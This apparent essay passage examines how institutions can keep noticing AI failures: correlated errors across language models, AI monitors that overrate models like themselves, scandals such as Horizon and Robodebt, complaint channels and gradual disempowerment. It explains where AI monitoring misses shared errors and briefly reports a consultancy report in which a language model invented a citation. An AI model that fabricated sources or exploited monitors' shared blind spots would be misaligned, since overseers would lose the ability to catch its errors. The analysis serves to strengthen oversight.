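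The accounting firm's case suggests another condition. Its software was reliable and the skill was fairly narrow, so by the first two tests the loss should have been close to harmless. It became a problem because the firm gave up the software while it still owed its clients the work. An institution can more safely lose a skill if it could replace the AI as quickly and easily as a person can replace a broken calculator, with a system that doesn't share the fault, and if the work could wait until then.

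### What it takes to recognise a failure

Checking work can be much easier than doing it. A teacher can confirm that a school timetable never puts two classes in one room, even if she could not have drawn it up. In programming, Shen and Tamkin expect people who oversee AI to need to find faults, read code and understand the ideas behind it, but to have less need to remember exactly how to write each command. They therefore left code-writing out of their quiz. They also found that programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it in, so some of the labour of doing a job contributes little to understanding it.

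However, the quiz tested the skills a checker needs, and the AI group lacked them. The other group seems to have learned them by making mistakes and fixing them. Checking and doing may be different skills, but people have mostly learned to check work by doing it. An institution that wants checkers who have never done the job will need another way to train them. None of these experiments trained people only to check and then tested them on an AI system's real failures.

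How much of the old skill a checker needs also depends on how the AI fails. If the colonoscopy software marks a harmless fold of the bowel, the doctor only has to recognise the fold, but she needs all her old skill to find a growth that the software misses. Someone who couldn't decide any single case may still spot a failure that affects many. For example, a statistician might notice that refusals have doubled, but would need an expert to judge whether they were wrong.

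The benefits officer can notice an absurd award without being able to calculate one by hand. But when the AI recommends a refusal for undeclared income because of a £900 deposit, nothing on the page looks absurd. To suspect that the money was a loan from the claimant's sister, she probably needs to have read many bank statements and asked many people about them.

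## Why several checkers can miss the same error

The benefits officer doesn't have to catch every mistake herself if somebody else will. An auditor may pull the file, a welfare adviser may read the refusal letter, an appeal judge may ask about the £900, or a journalist may notice that many people refused for undeclared income had borrowed from relatives. These people have different training, evidence and reasons to look, so when one misses a mistake, another may well catch it.

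Now suppose the auditor screens files with the same language model that prepared the decision, the adviser pastes the letter into a chatbot built on that model, and the journalist uses the model to search appeal rulings. If the model tends to treat any unexplained deposit as income, all three will probably get the same wrong answer, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. Errors that several checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

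### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose five checkers each miss 20% of errors, independently of one another. The chance that all five miss a given error is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or 0.032%, so about three out of 10,000 errors get through.

Suppose instead that 10% of errors are invisible to all five, while each checker still misses 20% overall. Half of each checker's misses then come from the shared blind spot. The other half, equal to 10% of all errors, must come from the 90% that are visible, so each checker misses 0.1/0.9, or about 11.1%, of the visible errors. If the checkers miss those independently, the share that all five miss is

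0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ ≈ 0.1 + 0.000015 ≈ 10.0%

About 1,000 of the 10,000 errors now get through, more than 300 times as many, although no single checker has got worse.

| Checkers | All miss the error, if independent | All miss the error, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 10.0% |

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses the same formula for groups of AI models, and proves that how often pairs of models fail together does not determine how often the whole group does. In the example, each checker misses 20% of errors and any two both miss 11.1%. Those rates would be the same if about 26% of errors escaped exactly three of the five checkers, 5.6% escaped exactly four, and none escaped all five, with every combination of checkers equally likely. An institution that wants to know how often all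 its checkers miss the same error therefore has to test them all on the same cases. A shared blind spot also undermines attempts to estimate undetected errors by comparing two reviewers, because errors that neither can see do not appear in the comparison.

### How often language models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistake. It uses the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

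Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects and on which models and questions one chooses.

People are a better comparison. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

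9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. But that estimate comes from pooled labels rather than real panels, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes just a less popular reading.

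When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Disagreement was more useful for finding errors. The models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items, including about 250 of the 280 that the majority got wrong. Someone who checked every disagreement would have come across about 90% of the majority's errors, but would have had to read two-thirds of the items.

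The results for law are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, including about nine-tenths of the questions the vote got wrong. An office will therefore catch more errors if people check the answers whenever models disagree than if it accepts the majority answer, provided it has enough staff to do the checking.

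Multiple-choice tests make it look as if models almost never all fail the same question, because among dozens of models at least one will usually pick the right option by luck. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without the options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, every model failed ten questions (12.7%). On open-ended mathematics, 67 models all failed 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), and on programming, 18 models all failed five of 63 (7.9%). These counts are small, and some of the failures may be marking errors. Chen groups the mathematics problems with tests that models have nearly mastered, but the best model scored only 84%, which suggests that the automatic marking rejected some correct answers. Still, officials' questions rarely come with a list of options, so the open-ended results are more relevant.

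### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Much of the theory about shared algorithms starts with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Others had warned that an algorithm used everywhere could fail everywhere when conditions changed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even when conditions are normal and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

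In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Suppose one candidate is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiter independently ranks her first 60% of the time. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks her first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time. If both firms use their recruiters, the chance that one of them hires her is at least 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If both use the algorithm, they share one list and hire her only if she is in the top two, so the chance is 80%.

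Each firm nevertheless does better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other does. Its own chance of hiring her rises from 42% to 49% if the other firm uses a recruiter, and from 39% to 40% if the other uses the algorithm. These figures are made up and ignore cases where two separate lists start with the same wrong candidate. When both firms use the algorithm, the one choosing second gets only the next name on the same list, whereas a separate recruiter would have assessed the candidates afresh. Similarly, an auditor who reruns the department's own model doesn't get a fresh assessment. In this example, sharing the algorithm would be better than using separate recruiters if it put her in the top two more than 84% of the time.

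Kim and colleagues simulated a larger job market with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But the firms were all filling the same job, so good recruiters would also have agreed on many of the rejections, and the 20% must include people who were unsuited to it.

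Some researchers doubt that shared algorithms do much harm in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether they make it more likely that an applicant is shut out of every job. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss of overall welfare in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk does not seem grave. These arguments are reasonable for hiring, because when every firm rejects one applicant, someone else gets the job. There is no such offsetting benefit when an auditor and a newspaper overlook the same fault, so the arguments are less reassuring about checking.

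In finance, firms that share a model can also make the same mistake at the same moment. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a flash crash, a sudden collapse in prices, if several trading systems misread the same news. Firms can make shared mistakes without AI too. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' "converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly" when the economy changed. Each lender may have had good reason to use the best method available, and a supervisor checking the lenders one at a time could have approved them all. If the supervisor now reads the lenders' reports with the same model that the lenders used to write them, the supervisor may also miss what the lenders have in common.

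### When AI text becomes a source

Checkers can also lose their independence by relying on the same text. Suppose a chatbot wrongly states that any deposit over £500 counts as income. A charity uses the chatbot to write an advice page, and a local newspaper's AI tool repeats the claim from that page. When the benefits officer asks another chatbot about the rule, it searches the web and cites both. She sees two sources that seem to support the answer independently, but both repeat the first chatbot's mistake.

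Kasneci and Kasneci describe how a weakly supported answer can turn into a polished document that no longer shows any uncertainty. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that, with AI, plausible text takes far less effort to produce than to verify. They also note that officials have treated fluent, well-argued letters as a rough sign that the writer knew and cared about an issue. If most people write with AI, that sign means little, even when every letter comes from a real person and reflects their opinion.

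People copied each other's errors long before language models, and an official can still avoid repeating one by checking the regulation itself, which an AI search tool can help her find faster. Kasneci and Kasneci hypothesize a spiral in which AI text degrades the information that people need to oversee AI, but they do not measure it.

Researchers have tested a narrower version of this idea, in which AI models learn from the output of earlier models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and the output eventually became nonsense, a process they called model collapse. That year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse if they kept the original human text and added the AI text to it. This is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up. Models have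 also improved a great deal since 2024 despite all the AI text online, so outright collapse seems unlikely while developers have good human data and choose their training text carefully.

A gradual loss of rare content is more plausible, and institutions have more reason to worry about it. A model could lose the ability to recognise rare warnings, such as five letters about a switched-off alarm at a water plant, while it kept improving on common topics.

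### AI that checks AI

People can't read everything, so institutions will want AI to check the work of other AI. The people who checked a sample in the water review would have had about a 30% chance of seeing any of those five letters. An AI monitor could read all 50,000 responses. If it recognised each letter half the time, independently of the others, it would find at least one 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The letters would resemble each other, so a monitor that missed one would probably miss more. But even if it always found all five or none, its chance of finding them would be 50%, still higher than the 30% for people checking a sample.

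There is good evidence that AI can catch errors that people miss. The colonoscopy software helped doctors find more growths in randomised trials. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to criticise computer code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in training examples that people had rated flawless. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it raised fewer false alarms than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs. Growths and bugs are fairly well defined, however, and a monitor may do less well at judging whether a refusal was fair.

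AI monitors can also be too lenient towards models like themselves. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, grading other models against its answers. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were mistaken. A department that installed a better system but kept its old monitor might therefore see the recorded error rate go up. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues similarly that, in software security, a model family that writes, defends and tests a program will tend to overlook the kinds of flaw it introduced.

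Switching to a monitor from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models on true and false claims. If the two models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, r also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing models that behave differently may not help much either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*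 (2026) found that groups picked for diversity gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other equally capable groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

Under this formula, improving each checker's accuracy often seems to matter more than lowering r. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. Reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both miss from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each checker's miss rate to 10%, with r still at 0.36, lowers it to 4.2%. Even if r then rose to 0.6, the share would be 6.4%. So although better models' mistakes are more alike, together they can still let fewer errors through. The remaining errors will be harder to find, however, because the checkers will disagree about fewer of them.

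### What else has to be independent

Two unrelated models will still make the same mistake if they have the same incomplete evidence. Even a very good monitor cannot find what an AI summary of an asylum interview left out if it reads only the summary. In the benefits case, bank statements alone may not show that the £900 came from the claimant's sister, so a monitor would also need the claimant's letters or the result of a phone call.

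Checkers can also miss the same error because they share instructions. If the department tells both systems to treat unexplained deposits as income, the monitor will confirm that the first system followed the rule but will not flag that the rule is wrong. It would be better to tell the monitor to look for innocent explanations that the first system did not consider. Preferably, someone other than the author of the original rule should write that instruction.

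The monitor's operator decides how suspicious a case must be to raise an alarm and who is told. A department trying to clear a backlog has a reason to limit the number of alarms, and the supplier of the system being monitored has a reason to keep them quiet. An outside auditor with its own access to the files is therefore a more independent check than a second model inside the department, even if the auditor uses the same model as the department. Buying from several suppliers makes the models more varied, but they can still share evidence and instructions, and a manager can still ignore their alarms.

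An office can check for some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and, separately, its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Using the models' ordinary text answers, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted. It cannot expose the others, because a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite is consistent.

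### Forecasts as an early warning

AI can also help institutions anticipate problems, which is the third level of situation awareness. A ministry could have a forecasting system estimate each week how likely judges are to overturn more than 30% of its refusals next quarter, and investigate if the probability jumps. There are too few expert human forecasters to do this for thousands of questions.

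AI forecasts are now accurate enough for this to be worth trying. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026. The 0.26-point lead could easily be chance. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against people with exceptional forecasting records. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who now works with an AI forecasting company, reports that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup in August. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people.

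Adding more bots to a team does not make it better. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. Bots may also be less independent of people than they look, because some forecasting questions include the current prediction market price, which human traders helped set.

The bots' errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three older models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. This probably overstates how many flaws the models share, because real events are partly unpredictable, and that alone can make errors correlate. For example, two forecasters who both give heads a 50% chance before every coin toss will have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake.

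Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters and found none on 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. But the study compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, so it cannot show how far people who forecast with AI every day now share its errors.

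Someone also has to choose the questions for a forecasting system. Forecasts can give a ministry earlier warning of trouble with an appeal rate it already watches, but nobody will order a weekly forecast about an alarm they do not know exists. AI can suggest questions that officials have not thought of, and including suggestions from people who work at the plants will make the questions more varied.

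## How complaints and outside evidence reach decision makers

The workers at the water plant knew about the switched-off alarm before any official did. People outside an institution often know first, because they have the evidence or suffer the harm. The benefits claimant knows that the £900 came from her sister. To get anything changed, she has to recognise that the decision is wrong, attribute the mistake to the system that prepared the decision, and report it to someone who can act. That person then has to believe her and fix both her case and whatever caused the error.

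Potential complaints are lost at every step. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 people. If 600 realise that the decision about them is wrong, a fifth of those suspect the system, and a quarter of those complain about it, the institution receives 30 complaints. If these are spread evenly over ten offices, each office receives three, which a manager could easily put down to bad luck.

Official inquiries have traced what happened to such complaints in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands. Most of the technology involved was not AI.

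### Horizon and the scattered complaints

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software that calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. The sub-postmasters who ran most branches as independent businesses had to make up any shortfall, and bugs in the software made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The first reports of errors date from 2000, according to *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*, a House of Lords briefing (Evennett, 2024).

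A sub-postmaster who had counted the till twice could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the Horizon software, her own typing mistake or theft by an assistant. *Post Office ‘Horizon’ Cases*, by the CCRC, the body that reviews possible wrongful convictions, explains why. Sub-postmasters had no access to information about the software, there was no longer a paper trail, and Horizon had no option to dispute a figure. Call-centre staff had instructions to tell sub-postmasters who phoned for help that nobody else was having problems.

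With that answer, the Post Office threw away its best evidence. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 1% chance that the software is seriously faulty, and that a complaint like hers is three times as likely if the software is faulty. One complaint raises the odds from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%, so the manager can reasonably suspect the caller instead. Five independent complaints multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, bringing the chance to about 71%. But if five managers each hear one complaint, each still puts the chance at about 3%.

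The Post Office also made it dangerous to complain. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*, the Post Office bankrupted Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who had refused to pay a shortfall he blamed on the Horizon computer system, after spending more than £300,000 on a court case against him. When another sub-postmaster, Seema Misra, was convicted, the Post Office's head of criminal law told colleagues that the result would stop others "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

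The complaints had little effect until outsiders put them together. Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster in Wales, contacted Computer Weekly in 2004, and in 2009 the magazine published the claims of seven sub-postmasters. A campaign group formed that year, and 555 claimants eventually sued. In December 2019 they settled for £42.5 million plus costs, of which £31 million went to the company that had funded their case. Days later, the High Court ruled that the original system had not been robust enough and had contained bugs.

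By February 2024, courts had overturned only 103 of an estimated 983 convictions. A television drama about the scandal had aired that January, and on 10 January the prime minister promised a law to quash the convictions. The law took effect in May. The drama had drawn public attention to a case whose main facts the High Court had established four years earlier.

Compensation has taken years more. Williams (2025), the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, said in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* that the main scheme for shortfalls had 9,887 eligible claims by early June 2025, with more than 3,000 unresolved. He wants an independent body to run such schemes in future, because victims will not trust one run by the organisation that wronged them. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that the inquiry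 also found a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves because of what had happened to them.

The time to detection depends on when someone able to act recognised the failure, and that date is still unknown. The inquiry has concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty while they were insisting it was accurate. But in July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the volumes on the events themselves would not be finished for some months.

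Horizon is a poor guide to how easily people will recognise AI errors. Anyone could compare its figures with the cash on hand, and accountants could examine its transaction logs years later. When an AI system misjudges whether a claimant is telling the truth, there is no evidence that is as easy to check.

### How Robodebt survived its defeats

The main problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme was its method, though it also had many technical faults. The welfare department compared the income that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight with figures their employers had given the tax office, often for a whole year. If the two did not match and the recipient did not explain why, a computer spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in half a year of work, then lose her job and live on benefits. Her income in the second half would be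 zero, but averaging would give A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the department would demand money back.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the first warning came before the scheme existed. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), government lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging.

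After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Debt notices did not explain the calculation. Many letters went to old addresses, and if nobody replied, the computer averaged the person's income. The department had reason to expect that many people would not reply, because only about 40% had made contact in its 2015 pilots.

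Even so, the complaints quickly reached the press and the minister. By January 2017 newspapers had run many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the main association of welfare charities had written to the minister explaining that averaging was the cause. Ministers responded by attacking the critics and insisting that nothing about the system had changed.

People who appealed to a tribunal could win, and several tribunal members ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. According to *Like reading your own obituary* in The Canberra Times, the department never appealed the 2017 rulings of one of those members, Terry Carney. First-level decisions were not published, but an appeal would have made his rulings public. When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019,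 the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

A department can save money by conceding individual appeals without admitting that its method is wrong. In a made-up example, a department raises 100,000 false debts of A$2,000 each and 1% of people appeal. Conceding every appeal costs it A$2 million, while admitting that the method is wrong costs A$200 million. Each concession also settles the case of the person with the best reason to keep challenging the method.

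The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, but his investigation made things worse. Officials first gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging. They handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it, and gave a false explanation with it. His report concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, and ministers then repeatedly cited it against critics.

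The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. Its own Solicitor-General had advised that the method could not establish a debt, and the government was close to defeat in a second Federal Court case. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion. The number of victims depends on who is included, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it above 500,000. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028.

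More accurate technology would not have prevented this, because the computer averaged incomes as its designers intended. Robodebt is therefore better evidence of how governments treat unwelcome information than of how hard AI errors are to find. The rule was simple enough that anyone with old payslips could show its result was wrong, but few people could show that a machine-learning model's score was wrong.

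### Dutch parents and the courts that ruled against them

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

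In 2014 officials stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childminding agency, and some of the parents challenged the decision with a lawyer's help. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the families' treatment, and a legal adviser inside the authority wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. Journalists and two members of parliament kept pursuing the case. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the compensation programme has since recognised many more.

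Independent judges did hear these parents' complaints. But the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so each time a parent lost, the authority gained another ruling to rely on. The inquiry blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers.

This system was the closest of the three to modern AI. But the model only selected people for checking. Officials, lawmakers and judges imposed the ruinous repayments, so the scandal is weak evidence about how much harm the model itself added. The model did make the harm harder to attribute, because parents had no way to know why the authority had picked them.

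### What the delays have in common

| | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Error reports, 2000 | Government lawyers, late 2014 | Parents and their lawyer, 2014 |
| What forced correction | High Court judgments, then a television drama | Federal Court cases | Press, parliament and a court's change of mind |
| From warning to a decisive ruling or change of policy | 19 years | 5 years | 5 years |
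| Scale | An estimated 983 convictions and nearly 10,000 shortfall claims | 381,000 people refunded | About 26,000 parents in early estimates |

In each case the error initially brought the institution money. Sub-postmasters paid for shortfalls that did not exist, and benefit recipients repaid money they did not owe. If the systems had paid out too much, the finance department would probably have investigated much sooner. An institution that wants to find its own mistakes should therefore look hardest for errors in its own favor, because nobody inside has a budget reason to complain about them.

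The people harmed were also easy to disbelieve. Managers and ministers were already looking for thieves and welfare cheats, so claims of innocence sounded like what a guilty person would say. Reviewers who defer to an automated system make this worse, but the Post Office and the Australian government went further and defended their systems against evidence of errors.

These scandals are famous because somebody eventually forced a correction, so they cannot show how many faults institutions fix quietly after the first few complaints, or how many never come to light.

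### An AI error that an outsider caught

Outside evidence can also lead to a quick correction. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The consultancy Deloitte had written the review for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a colleague. The book did not exist, and Rudge told the press. By early October the government had published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of its fee.

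That correction took three months even though the report was public, an expert happened to read it, anyone could confirm in minutes that the book did not exist, and the department could admit the mistake without giving up a policy. None of these conditions holds for the asylum interview summaries, which claimants never see.

### How AI changes the path of a complaint

AI makes complaints easier to write. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints to the American consumer finance regulator and found that people began using language models to write them soon after ChatGPT appeared. These complaints were more likely to win some relief from the company. Early users of AI may already have been better at complaining, but the researchers' experiments also suggested that clearer writing helped. Help with writing could matter a great deal where few people now complain.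 According to KFF, a health policy research organisation, Americans with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, although insurers reversed 44% of the denials they did appeal.

But the effort of writing also kept the number of submissions within what staff could read. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how activists flooded American election offices with records requests after the 2020 election, forcing Maricopa County in Arizona to take staff away from running elections. The activists did this without advanced AI, which lets one person send thousands of differently worded requests. Many agencies are legally required to process them all. Each sender gains by submitting more, but everyone waits longer as a result. Agencies may then require complicated forms or charge for faster service, which shuts out people with little time or money.

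Appeals are harder to flood than open consultations, because only someone who has received a decision can appeal it, and an office can match each appeal to a file. But a claimant can still send 60 pages where she once would have sent two.

Good writing also becomes weaker evidence that a complaint is sound. In the Horizon example, each complaint tripled the odds of a fault. If AI helps mistaken people write equally convincing complaints, each might multiply the odds by only 1.2, and a manager would need 30 complaints to be as confident as she used to be after five. She can recover much of the lost information by giving less weight to the prose and checking facts such as dates and bank records, but checking takes staff time, and a flood of complaints leaves less of it.

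Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest replacing some open comment channels with platforms where people vote on short statements, or with randomly chosen panels of citizens. Both are harder to flood if organisers can confirm that participants are real people. But these methods suit questions of opinion better than reports of faults. For example, five workers who know that an alarm has been switched off would lose almost any vote on which problems matter most, and a random panel would probably include none of them.

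Agencies can instead use AI to sort and answer complaints, though the same researchers warn that its errors would determine whose complaints get heard. If an assistant used the same evidence and rule as the system that refused the benefits claimant, it would probably confirm the refusal, and officials might never see her letter. A different assistant could compare her complaint with all the others and tell both her and a manager that 212 people have reported the same problem, which is the opposite of what the Post Office's call centre did. However, the department that made the mistake would usually choose which assistant to install.

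It is harder to find good evidence that agencies detect and fix their own faults this way. The consultation tool lost themes outside the common ones, which suggests that AI sorting could miss an unusual complaint. Better pattern-finding would have done little about Robodebt, because newspapers were already reporting the pattern.

### Whether institutions will still have a reason to listen

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken institutions' motive to correct errors. Institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the wealth, a government could lose people's cooperation with little harm to itself, so it would have less reason to consult them or correct its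 mistakes. The organisations that relied most on AI would gain money and influence over the rules, which would make the change hard to reverse. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system rebelling. People might still be able to file complaints and go to tribunals, but doing so would lead to fewer and fewer corrections.

Countries whose governments rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because governments that do not need to tax their citizens are often less accountable to them. But Norway built strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so factors other than dependence on taxpayers can also make a government responsive.

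The Horizon case also complicates the argument, because the Post Office ignored sub-postmasters' complaints for years even though it depended on them and other independent operators, who ran 11,567 of its 11,684 branches in 2023. It needed sub-postmasters as a group but could replace any one of them. They gained leverage only by organising and suing, and later by winning voters' sympathy. This suggests that consent and law can protect people whose work gives them little individual power. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that courts and elections restrain a government only while defying them would hurt it, and they expect AI to weaken that condition.

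Another objection is that institutions were already unresponsive. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent influence after accounting for those of the wealthy and organised interests. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those questions, so ordinary people often got what they wanted anyway. If Gilens and Page are right, AI can reduce responsiveness by less than the argument assumes, but what remains could also be lost sooner. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take a middle position, that AI can intensify existing inequalities of influence.

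Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, doubts that better complaint procedures would be enough, because using them takes expertise that institutions will have lost. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without such measures and in 25 to 35 years with them. No society has gone through this process, so the dates reflect the model's assumptions and are not a forecast to plan around. One useful point from the simulation is that an institution has to protect its ability to handle complaints before it loses the people who can judge them.

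A government can also adopt rules that require it to listen to people it does not need. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency give frontline staff a real channel for criticism, tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings, and have senior managers spend time in frontline jobs. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions. The *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Under these rules, a ruling like Carney's should reach both the public and the head of the department. The department head could still ignore it but would find it much harder to claim not to have known about it.

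## Measuring whether an institution would notice a failure

Even if a department has adopted every rule for listening to complaints, someone has to test it to find out whether it would notice a fault in its AI. Human-factors researchers have tested individual operators since the late 1980s with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised for fighter pilots.

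### Stopping the simulation to ask what is happening

A pilot flies a simulated mission. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment she can't predict, blanks the displays and asks her questions drawn at random from a long list. Some test perception (where are the other aircraft?), some comprehension (which is the greatest threat?) and some projection (which will soon be in range?). The experimenter marks her answers against the simulator's record, or against the judgement of an expert who could see everything. An answer counts as right if it is close enough, for example within 10 miles an hour of the true speed. The random draw matters because a pilot who expected questions about fuel would watch the fuel gauge, and her score could rise while her overall picture got worse.

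*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 earlier reviews to compare 38 ways of measuring awareness, and found the most evidence of validity for SAGAT. In 152 studies where researchers expected awareness to differ, for example between two displays, SAGAT detected a difference in 85.5%. In the 64 studies that used the method as intended, the figure was 94%. Both figures may be too high, because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no difference. There is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores, and reviewers disagree about whether freezing the task to ask questions disturbs people's work.

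People are poor judges of how aware they are. Their ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, according to Moens and colleagues. So a survey asking managers whether they feel well informed about their AI, though much easier than measuring their awareness directly, would reveal little about whether they are.

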